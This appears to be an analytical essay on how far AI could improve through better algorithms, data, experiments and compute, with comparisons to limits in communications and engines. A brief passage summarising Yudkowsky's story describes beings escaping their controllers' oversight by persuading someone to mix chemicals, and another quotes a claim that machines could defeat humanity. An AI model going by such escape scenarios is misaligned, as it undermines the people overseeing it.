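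AI has made more progress on a related problem. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP, the counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, are different. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why this doesn't settle whether P and NP are different: ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, and may be much more powerful than the machines in the proof.

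Fortnow doesn't expect anyone, human or machine, to settle P versus NP in his lifetime, and says nobody has a good approach. Aaronson now feels that a proof that P and NP differ "is not far". He had not expected the lower limit on matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P versus NP, but AI proved it within two months of the new algorithm. A reader of Fortnow's post objected that a human lifetime is a poor guide because AI might soon do centuries of mathematical research in months. After 2026 that objection is hard to dismiss, although progress on related problems doesn't guarantee an answer to P versus NP.

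Whether P equals NP might make little practical difference. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs handle the problems people care about. Aaronson, in a passage that Gwern quotes, observes that a proof that they differ would limit human brains as much as computers. He adds that machines would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

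## How much room for improvement is left in algorithms

Better rules of thumb are software improvements, and software accounts for about 12 of the 23 orders of magnitude by which Forethought estimates AI could improve on Earth. That is more than better chips and more chips combined. The figure comes from comparing how much computation a machine and a person need to learn.

### A training run and a human lifetime

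Forethought puts the learning in a human lifetime at 10²⁴ FLOP. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so this is equivalent to a brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second throughout. The machine in the comparison is GPT-6, which did not exist when the estimate appeared in March 2025. Training compute had grown 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and Forethought assumed that it would grow as much again by GPT-6:

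2 × 10²⁵ × 5,000 = 10²⁹ FLOP

On these figures, a person learns with 100,000 times fewer operations than GPT-6. If an operation in GPT-6 is as useful as one in a brain, software has room to improve by the same factor before it learns as efficiently as a human.

Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for learning better than a human does. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they study could be better chosen. The brain is also "severely undertrained", meaning it gets too little experience for its size. Its learning methods came from evolution's blind search and have to work in living cells. Added to the original 5, this gives a range of 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

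The amount added for surpassing the brain is the weakest part of the estimate. It is a judgement about a kind of learner nobody has built, and it accounts for the full width of the range. It also partly concerns better teaching material, which Forethought counts as software.

The first five orders of magnitude depend on whether a brain operation and a chip operation are comparable. We can count a chip's operations exactly, but 10¹⁵ a second is only a guess at how many it would take to do a brain's work. If it took 10¹³, a lifetime of learning would take 10²² FLOP and software would have two more orders of magnitude to gain, while if it took 10¹⁷, software would have two fewer. Forethought acknowledges that GPT-6's operations might be more or less useful than the brain's, but treats them as equal because it has no better estimate.

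The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped how the brain learns before any particular person was born. Leaving it out is reasonable when estimating headroom, because anyone who has a learning method can reuse it without repeating the search for it. But this means the estimate doesn't measure how hard the method would be to find.

### Replacing the assumed GPT-6

OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. The largest runs that Ho and colleagues analysed in late 2025 used about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so another year at that pace would bring the largest runs to about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August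 2026, discusses a proposal that uses a lower figure, 10²⁶, as the current level.

| Training compute | Gap to a human lifetime (orders of magnitude) | With 4 to 10 added | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹, as assumed in 2025 | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 2 × 10²⁷, extrapolated | 3.3 | 7.3 to 13.3 | 10.3 |
| 10²⁶, the lower figure | 2 | 6 to 12 | 9 |

These figures lower the estimate by 1.7 to 3 orders of magnitude if GPT-6 has learned about as much as a person does. In research mathematics it has probably learned more than almost anyone, so the gap there may be smaller still. At tasks that need judgement, where METR found recent models weaker, developers using the same methods might need another hundredfold increase in compute to match a person, which would add two orders of magnitude back. The gap therefore varies by task, and I think 12 orders of magnitude is nearer the top of the plausible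 range than the middle.

### What human learning proves

As Ord argues, human learning shows that better algorithms than today's exist, because people learn from far less text than language models do. The Chinchilla recipe uses about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion parameters. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 30 years would take in about 330 million words, about 4,000 times less. People also learn from sight and touch, so counting words exaggerates their advantage. But people who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason, so sight can't explain all of that advantage.

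This proves that it is possible to learn from less text. Whether such learning also takes less computation depends on the 10²⁴ figure, which is uncertain. And we can't tell from one successful learner how fast results would improve with more computation. To know that, we would have to see what a brain a thousand times larger could learn.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute later systems need to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), applied this method to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold each year. They also cite Katja Grace's survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields, in which better algorithms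 had contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much to progress as better hardware. Grace considered these figures optimistic, because fields that are progressing quickly attract more attention and are easier to measure.

Language models have improved faster. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of open models.

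Ho and colleagues got a central estimate of sixfold in 2025 from their combined scale of benchmark results. They assume that capability rises by a fixed amount, K, with each tenfold increase in training compute. If better algorithms also add b units a year at constant compute, the yearly gain in efficiency is

10^(b/K)

Because K is in the exponent, small changes to it matter a great deal. The same paper contains three quite different answers:

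| How they estimated K | K | b | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all models together | 0.51 | 0.21 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Within families of Llama models | 0.39 | 0.30 | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| From a regression on compute and release date | 0.28 | 0.37 | 20 | 7 to 40 |

Pooling all models overstates how much compute helps. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the pooled K includes some of the benefit of the algorithms. Comparing models within a family avoids this because they share a training recipe, but there were only three families with four models each. For the newest, Llama 3.1, K was so low that the estimated gain was 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that estimate but don't know what is wrong with it.

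The regression is meant to separate the effects of compute and time directly, but the two rose together, so the data give little basis for separating them. Its interval of 7 to 40 covers only statistical error. Comparing individual models is even less reliable. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, algorithms would improve 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

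The estimates also cover different things. The 2024 figure is for pre-training alone, while benchmark scores also reflect reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. For all three combined, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate of 3.5-fold and another, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, of tenfold. If software could still improve by ten orders of magnitude, that improvement would take 21 years at threefold a year, 13 at sixfold and less than eight at 20-fold.

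### Whether algorithms change the constant or the exponent

All these calculations assume that a better algorithm multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. Ord thinks this is roughly what has happened, and that better algorithms have left the returns to compute as poor as before. He compares this to repeatedly speeding up a method that takes exponential time, which computer scientists wouldn't call great progress. Similarly, Lu thinks engineering improvements, such as numbers with fewer bits and better kernels, make the scaling law easier to follow without changing it.

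In a scaling law, the avoidable error is

A ÷ C^α

where C is compute. A better algorithm can lower the constant A, raise the exponent α, or do both. Gundlach and colleagues tested which of these happened by training small models of three kinds. One was an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017, which reads text in order and carries a running memory. The others were a modern transformer and a "retro" transformer without four later refinements. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

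The move to transformers therefore changed the exponent substantially, while the later refinements hardly did. Using the fitted curves, we can work out how much compute a modern transformer would save over ten orders of magnitude, compared with an improvement that always saves a factor of seven:

| Compute used by the LSTM | Compute a transformer needs for the same error | Saving | Saving if only the constant changed |
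|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7-fold | 7-fold |
| 10²¹ | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 180-fold | 7-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²² | 4,400-fold | 7-fold |

A researcher who tested both improvements at 10¹⁶ FLOP would see no difference between them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the innovations they consider made training 3,360 times more efficient in total between 2012 and 2023. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer and the switch from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's advice on dividing compute between model size and data. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might have been only 20-fold.

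The evidence for the larger numbers is weak. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rely on extending the curves by several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter, depending on the direction, lowers the total from 3,360 to 485 or raises it to 36,000. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them for as long as they have tuned transformers. The conclusion that most of the gain came from the two changes is more robust, since it holds under all of these variations in the exponents.

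Gundlach and colleagues have the better account of the past decade, but Ord's complaint about poor returns still holds. Halving the avoidable error takes about 31,000 times as much compute with the LSTM's exponent and about 1,700 times as much with the transformer's, which is a huge improvement but still a poor return. (Both figures are far above the Chinchilla figure of 50 to 90, partly because the data and the way of dividing text into tokens were different.)

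Yearly rates of algorithmic progress are also harder to interpret because they depend on which older model is used for comparison. If developers train the same kind of transformer with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, even without any new algorithms. Measured against an earlier transformer, the same models show no algorithmic progress. Some of what looks like better software is therefore the result of more hardware, so the room for improvement in hardware and the room for improvement in algorithms can't simply be added together.

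Transformers may not be the only improvement whose benefit grows with scale. A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this halves the compute needed at every scale, but Forethought cites studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold reductions at larger scales, and found that the reduction keeps growing. Other improvements help less as scale increases. One study found that filtering out low-quality training text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is better to keep the text.

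### Improving software on fixed hardware

Software on a fixed set of chips must stop improving eventually, because only finitely many programs fit on them. If most gains need growing compute, it could stop much sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further achieves nothing until T rises too.

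Past gains may have depended on scale because researchers expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would benefit from it. With fixed hardware, they would have reason to look for different ones. Forethought adds that each new level of compute may make a new set of algorithms useful, so freezing compute at 10³² FLOP might leave far more to discover than freezing it at 10²⁷. But a freeze would also make discovery harder. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

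Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that part needed no compute at all, training would be only twice as efficient.

By 2026 AI was doing enough AI research to allow some estimates of whether better software alone could make AI progress accelerate, with compute and human staff held constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines this question using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' measure, on which a tenfold gain in effective compute is worth about 15 points. In the past, algorithmic efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. If that continues, progress accelerates only if a tenfold gain in efficiency produces AI that multiplies research effort at least tenfold. This means that each point on the index must raise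 research effort by at least about 15 per cent.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, so a tenfold gain in efficiency would multiply research effort by less than four. The fourfold figure is probably too high because it is self-reported. A METR survey of technical workers found productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only 4 or 5 per cent per point.

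Other evidence from 2026 shows AI's contribution rising quickly. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2 to 8 per cent in a year. More code doesn't necessarily mean better algorithms. The quality of models' research decisions is a closer test. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. Models also beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often failed at complex debugging.

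OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find AI much more valuable than before, but it also means that some of the extra output came from using more compute, which would not be possible if hardware were fixed.

The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the newest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones did. For example, if productivity had gone from double to quadruple over the last four points, the recent rate would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. The available surveys can't rule this out, and they predate the models released in the autumn of 2026.

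## What computation cannot learn without data and experiments

Even a perfect algorithm can't learn what its data don't contain. Mathematicians have worked out how this limit applies to an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, and have also shown how little data such a learner might need.

### The ideal learner

Ray Solomonoff, whose example of runaway growth Ord uses, proposed a universal method of prediction in 1964. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains that Solomonoff induction treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what generates the observations. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of writing it by flipping a coin for each bit, so short programs start with the most weight. Each observation eliminates the programs that would have produced something else. The predicted probability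 of an event is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs producing it.

Suppose the world runs on a program K bits long, with no element of chance. The method makes a mistake when it gives a probability below one half to what happens next. Each mistake eliminates more than half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less, and the true program's weight of 2⁻ᴷ always survives, so there can be at most K mistakes. If the world's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes in an endless series of predictions.

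In a world that involves chance, the best anyone can do is find the right probabilities. The error is then the gap between the predicted and the true probability, and Solomonoff proved that

total expected squared error < K ln 2 + a constant

The constant depends on the programming language and not on how long the predictions go on.

This bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Two worlds might look identical for a million observations and then diverge, and no amount of computation could tell them apart before that. An ideal learner therefore needs observations, but it may need few if the world is simple. The known laws of physics are fairly short when written as equations, but a program that predicts what a camera records must also describe the camera and everything in front of it, which probably takes far more bits.

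Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends the method from prediction to action with an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI weights all computable environments in the same way and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Genewein, Hutter and colleagues treat it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. Yet even AIXI would run experiments, because learning a fact now can lead to more reward later, though it would skip experiments that are useless.

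No computer can run Solomonoff induction or AIXI exactly, and their guarantees don't fully carry over to approximations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors that fall short of the ideal by a small average amount, η. In the worst case, the extra error in a particular world is about η × 2ᴷ, where K is the number of bits needed to describe that world. If η is a millionth of a bit and K is 30, the extra error could be around 1,000 bits, compared with about 30 for the ideal method. This happens when the predictor's flaws are concentrated in situations that are rare overall but common in that world. The weighted average of the extra error over all worlds is only about η. A system could therefore do very well on broad tests but badly in unusual cases, and Li and Teng suggest gathering more data about those cases.

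### Whether three frames of a falling apple are enough

In the 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that people come nowhere near these limits. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second, and the message stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits. Scientists spend ten years on it before the next one arrives. They work out that the messages are successive pictures of a world with different physics from ours, and by the fifth picture they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

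Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used very little of the information he had. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that finite data limits what anyone can deduce, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But a few pictures contain millions of bits, and halving the possibilities even a few hundred times would leave very few.

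The computational physicist titotal replied that most of those bits are redundant. Once 20 frames are enough to establish that an apple falls with constant acceleration, the 21st adds almost nothing. More frames wouldn't reveal that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. In ten seconds, this attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. To measure the attraction between objects, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

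The evidence that favours general relativity over Newton's theory is even harder to find. One piece is a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit. titotal also admits that the article's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity.

Yudkowsky and titotal are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky claims that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, and a good enough mathematician could put it there with no data. titotal asks what would show that it is true. If a superintelligence had a list of a million equally likely theories, it would need at least 20 yes-or-no experiments to find the right one, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Human scientists would probably need far more, but somebody might still have to build special equipment for each of the 20.

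The story supports this reading. The first picture leaves two rival theories, and only the second, ten years later, eliminates one. The humans escape the aliens' control after reading the aliens' physics papers and then persuading someone to mix chemicals for them. titotal doesn't think real AI would be limited to a few pictures. It starts with most of what people have written, including the results of their experiments.

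### A model that had never heard of Newton

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, all of it limited to the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. On this view, which they call the abstraction barrier, today's models are good at recombining human concepts but may be unable to form new ones from raw observations.

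The thought experiment is persuasive about quantum mechanics, but partly because the measurements that led physicists to the theory didn't exist in the seventeenth century. Even AIXI would have had little reason to prefer it. Newton's own theory would be a fairer test because the idea was missing but much of the evidence was already available, including Kepler's published laws of planetary motion.

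Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test with a cutoff of 1911, four years before Einstein completed general relativity. By then astronomers had known about the problem with Mercury's orbit for decades. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) mentions a recent attempt at this test, Machina Mirabilis, and also proposes testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If AI failed both tests, we could no longer blame its failure to revolutionise physics on a lack of simple discoveries left to make.

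Old text is too scarce to run the original thought experiment at full size. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), one of the largest historical models, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio in the Chinchilla recipe, so a much larger model would need more text to follow that recipe. If a smaller model failed, we couldn't conclude that one of modern size would fail too.

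In 2026, AI proved theorems that no human text contained, which counts against the strongest version of the barrier. But unlike a proof, a new law of physics has to be checked against observations of the world.

### Why better measurements buy so little foresight

The weather is hard to predict far ahead even though physicists know the laws behind it, because it is a chaotic system. If small errors grow at rate L, an initial error δ becomes δe^(Lt) after time t. A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size we can tolerate, and solving for that time gives the prediction horizon:

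T = (1/L) ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

Measuring ten times more precisely adds (ln 10)/L to the horizon, whatever the precision was before. For example, suppose that errors in temperature double every day and a half, so L is about 0.46 per day, and that we can tolerate an error of three degrees:

| Initial error (degrees) | Prediction horizon (days) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 12.3 |
| 0.001 | 17.3 |
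| 0.0001 | 22.3 |

Each row adds five days to the forecast. To forecast a year ahead, we would need an initial error of about 10⁻⁷³ degrees. The formula doesn't include compute. More compute can make a forecast more accurate by improving the model or combining measurements better, but it can't supply measurements that nobody made.

The formula overstates the gain from precision, because in the real atmosphere very small disturbances grow faster than large ones. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that in physics-based models the tiniest errors grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Each improvement in precision therefore adds less forecast time than the one before. If the first tenfold gain in the example added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, all of them together would add only ten days.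 Since the work of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in 1969, the usual estimate of the limit for detailed forecasts has been about two weeks.

Machine learning has improved weather forecasts without removing this limit. AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation. They learn from about 40 years of weather records, though by an old estimate, forecasting from data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate was too high by more than 28 orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to distrust confident claims about how much data a task needs.

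Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the success to the absence of small, fast motions from the training data, which lets the models learn the average effect of those motions without their rapid errors. The Pangu-Weather model makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days when it advances in 24-hour steps, but for only two days in one-hour steps. Such models also lack the butterfly effect, the explosive growth of the tiniest errors, so we can't conclude from their behaviour that the real atmosphere lacks it.

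*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the AI model GraphCast stayed useful for at least 33 days when its starting conditions were adjusted until its output matched the weather that followed. A forecaster couldn't make these adjustments, because they require already knowing the weather being predicted.

Many of the adjustments also seem to cancel GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim (2026) report in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* that adjusted starting conditions reduced GraphCast's ten-day error by 86 per cent on average, but reduced Pangu-Weather's by at most 21 per cent. When they accepted only adjustments that helped both models, the gap between the two models' gains shrank from 64 percentage points to 10. This suggests that better knowledge of the starting conditions would improve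 forecasts somewhat, but it doesn't show that month-long forecasts are possible in advance.

### Running out of text

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers of language models would run out of high-quality text to train on later this decade. Genewein and colleagues still cite that forecast and say models are growing faster than the supply of new text.

Under the Chinchilla recipe, the amount of training text has to grow with the square root of compute. A training run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a plausible size for the largest runs of 2026, would need about 80 trillion tokens, while filtered public collections have reached about three trillion. If compute then grew by the 11 orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for better chips and more chips on Earth, a run would need 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tokens. Eight billion people writing 30,000 words a day each would take more than two centuries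 to produce that much. With today's pre-training method, text would therefore run out long before the physical limits on computing mattered.

Developers have responded to the shortage of text by changing how they train models. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often use artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to take as much compute as general pre-training, or more. Models improved rapidly in 2026, so the shortage evidently hadn't stopped progress. Genewein and colleagues expect it to slow progress but not fundamentally block it, if developers can generate data as fast as they add compute.

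How well generated data can replace human text depends on whether something can check it. Models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output stop improving and can get worse. But suppose a model solves a programming problem once in every 100 attempts. A developer can run 10,000 attempts, test the programs automatically and train the model on the 100 or so that work. Those examples are much better than the model's typical output, so the developer has used compute to produce useful data. AlphaZero learned chess in a similar way, by using search to find better moves than its network would have chosen and then training the network on them.

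This works for games, code and formal proofs because the rules determine the right answer. It works much less well for judging an essay or a research plan, which fits the evidence from METR and from Kapoor and colleagues that AI is weaker on open-ended work. It also can't settle questions of fact about the outside world. A learner unsure which of two theories is true can't find out by generating more text from both.

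Simulated worlds are another source of experience. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent learned from a huge number of automatically generated tasks, which became harder partly because the other agents in them kept improving. Training like this can teach general skills such as planning, but the agent learns the simulator's physics, including any errors in it. Deployed systems can also learn from their users, who supply real information about what works. The amount of that information depends on how many users there are and how much time they spend, so adding chips doesn't automatically increase it.

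### The time experiments take

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long physical experiments can take. The company gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. In three years, a system that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person could do as much thinking as a person could in 30,000 years.

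More thought can't speed up lung scarring, which develops over months and years, so doctors have to wait to see whether the drug slows it. They also need many patients, because people differ and chance affects the results. The uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the number of patients, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many. A better trial design can remove some of the noise, but not the differences that nobody knows how to predict.

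Intelligence can still save time by reducing the number of experiments. A project with ten rounds, each consisting of two months of thinking and four months of testing, takes five years. Instant thinking would reduce that to 40 months, and also needing only five rounds, because the tests were better chosen, would reduce it to 20. An AI company with enough money and laboratories could also run a hundred such projects at once. It would get a hundred times as many results, but it wouldn't get any of them sooner.

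The delay matters most when each step depends on the last. An AI that improves its own chips has to wait for a factory to make each new design before it can build on the results.

### What simulation can shorten

A simulation can replace an experiment when people know the relevant laws, can measure the starting conditions well enough and have enough computing power for the calculation. Engineers can test a circuit on a computer before anyone manufactures it, and a faster computer shortens the test. Genewein and colleagues list cases where at least one of these conditions fails, including weather over long periods, living organisms, economies and societies. Some quantum systems also take too much computation to simulate exactly, even though physicists know the equations.

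Drug development is limited mostly by missing knowledge. Chemists can calculate how tightly a molecule is likely to bind to its target, which saves them from making thousands of poor candidates. But a simulation can't reveal a side effect that depends on a biological process nobody has discovered, which is partly why drugs are tested in trials.

Even where the underlying laws are unknown, AI can sometimes learn a simulator directly from data, as the weather models do. DeepMind's AlphaFold similarly learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on structures that biologists had spent decades measuring. A learned simulator of the human body would need records from a great many people. Data from each clinical trial could improve the simulator and so shorten later trials, but the first simulators would have to wait for data that are slow to collect. They might also fail where the data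 are sparse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI weather models have trouble forecasting extremes with no precedent in their training records.

AI research is in a better position than medicine because many of its experiments already run on computers. More compute lets researchers run more of them at once, and faster chips can shorten each one. The experiments still take time, particularly when researchers need to train large models to see whether an idea works. But a training run takes weeks or months, while a medical trial can take years because researchers have to wait for patients' bodies to change.

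## How close communications, engines and transport came to their physical limits

Other technologies had known physical limits before computing did. Physics limits how fast a noisy channel can carry data, how much work an engine can get out of heat and how fast anything can travel. Communications engineers have come within 1 per cent of their limit, at least in simulation. The best gas power stations have reached about three-quarters of theirs. Airliners fly at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and they stopped getting faster in the 1960s.

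### Communications

Every radio or telephone signal picks up noise, which can make a receiver mistake a 1 for a 0. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much data a channel can carry in spite of the noise:

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, W is the bandwidth (the width of the range of frequencies used) in hertz, P is the signal power and N is the noise power. For any data rate below C, some encoding makes errors as rare as the user wants, but no encoding can do this above C.

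Suppose a telephone line has a bandwidth of 3,400 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise. Its capacity is about 34,000 bits per second. Each doubling of the signal's power adds only 3,400 bits per second, so capacity grows logarithmically with power.

Error-correcting codes approach the capacity by adding redundant bits, which the receiver uses to repair mistakes. Peter Elias invented convolutional codes in 1955. These codes compute each transmitted bit from several neighbouring bits of the message, which spreads the information about each message bit over several transmitted bits. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi found an efficient way to decode them. For the Voyager probes of 1977, NASA added a Reed–Solomon code to repair the bursts of errors that the Viterbi decoder left.

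*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) traces how such codes closed the gap. The table gives its figures for how much energy per bit the receiver needs, in units of the noise power per hertz, to keep errors to about one bit in 100,000 or fewer. The minimum varies because the methods use different amounts of bandwidth and kinds of signal.

| Method | Energy needed per bit | Shannon's minimum | Ratio |
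|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 9.1 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Convolutional code, about 1970 | about 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional and Reed–Solomon codes, 1977 | 1.7 | 0.95 | 1.8 |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 1.17 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Low-density parity-check code, 2001 (simulated) | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima introduced the turbo code in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding* (1993). It encodes each block of data twice, the second time with the bits in scrambled order, and the receiver has a separate decoder for each version. The first decoder estimates how likely each bit is to be a 1, but passes on only what it inferred from the redundant bits, so that the second decoder doesn't count the same evidence twice. The second decoder does the same and sends its results back. After 18 rounds on blocks of 65,536 bits, the code needed only 0.7 decibels, or 17 per cent,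 more power than the theoretical minimum. Many experts assumed the result was a mistake, but other laboratories confirmed it within a year.

Low-density parity-check codes use many checks, each requiring that a small group of bits contain an even number of 1s. The decoder passes probabilities back and forth between the bits and the checks. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (2001), Chung, Forney and colleagues designed a code that could in theory work within 0.0045 decibels of Shannon's limit, or about 0.1 per cent in power, if its blocks were infinitely long. A simpler version came within 0.04 decibels, or 0.9 per cent, in a simulation with blocks of ten million bits.

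### What made the last step possible

Shannon proved that good codes exist, but as Forney explains in an earlier article, the proof did not show how to build one. Almost any code chosen at random is good if it is long enough, but such a code is hard to decode. A receiver that compared a noisy signal with every possible 1,000-bit message would have to make 2¹⁰⁰⁰ comparisons. Turbo and parity-check decoders aren't guaranteed to find the best answer, but the work in each round grows only in proportion to the length of the message.

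The decoders also needed better circuits. Robert Gallager had invented parity-check codes and a way to decode them by the early 1960s, but they were far too complex for the circuits of the time, and engineers largely forgot about them for more than 30 years. At a workshop in Florida in 1971, Ned Weldon gave a talk that became famous for claiming that "coding is dead". Irwin Jacobs stood up at the back, held up an integrated circuit and called it the future of coding. By 2006 circuits were about a million times faster. Costello and Forney think both men had a point, because the algebraic methods that dominated the field in 1971 had reached diminishing returns, while other methods had not.

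Even small gains were valuable. A space probe has little power and a weak signal, so a code that needs 20 per cent less energy per bit lets it send 25 per cent more data. The receiver on Earth can be as complicated as necessary. Telephone companies and modem makers also valued small improvements, but these took more and more computation. The V.34 modem standard of 1994 included an optional code that saved another 0.3 decibels, about 7 per cent of the power, but required four times as much decoding work. Another fourfold increase saved only 0.15 decibels more.

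V.34 was supposed to be the ultimate telephone modem, and its final version carried 33,600 bits per second. Four years after V.34 appeared, a new standard let users send data directly over the telephone network's digital links, which carried 56,000 or 64,000 bits per second. Shannon's formula still held, but it now applied to a different channel. Communications could keep improving after one channel reached its limit because engineers could move to another with more bandwidth or less noise.

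### Engines

An engine that runs on heat takes it in at a high temperature and gives some of it off at a lower one. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the two temperatures limit its efficiency. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T(cold) ÷ T(hot)

with both temperatures in kelvin. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 used steam at about 100 °C, or 373 kelvin. With cooling water at 15 °C, or 288 kelvin, the limit was 23 per cent. The engine probably turned less than 1 per cent of the energy in its coal into work. It sprayed cold water into the cylinder on every stroke to condense the steam, then had to heat the same cylinder up again.

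James Watt roughly doubled the fuel efficiency of steam engines by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so that the cylinder could stay hot. Engineers in Cornwall later improved on his engine by using steam at higher pressure. They had a strong reason to save fuel, because Cornish mines needed a lot of pumping and coal was expensive there.

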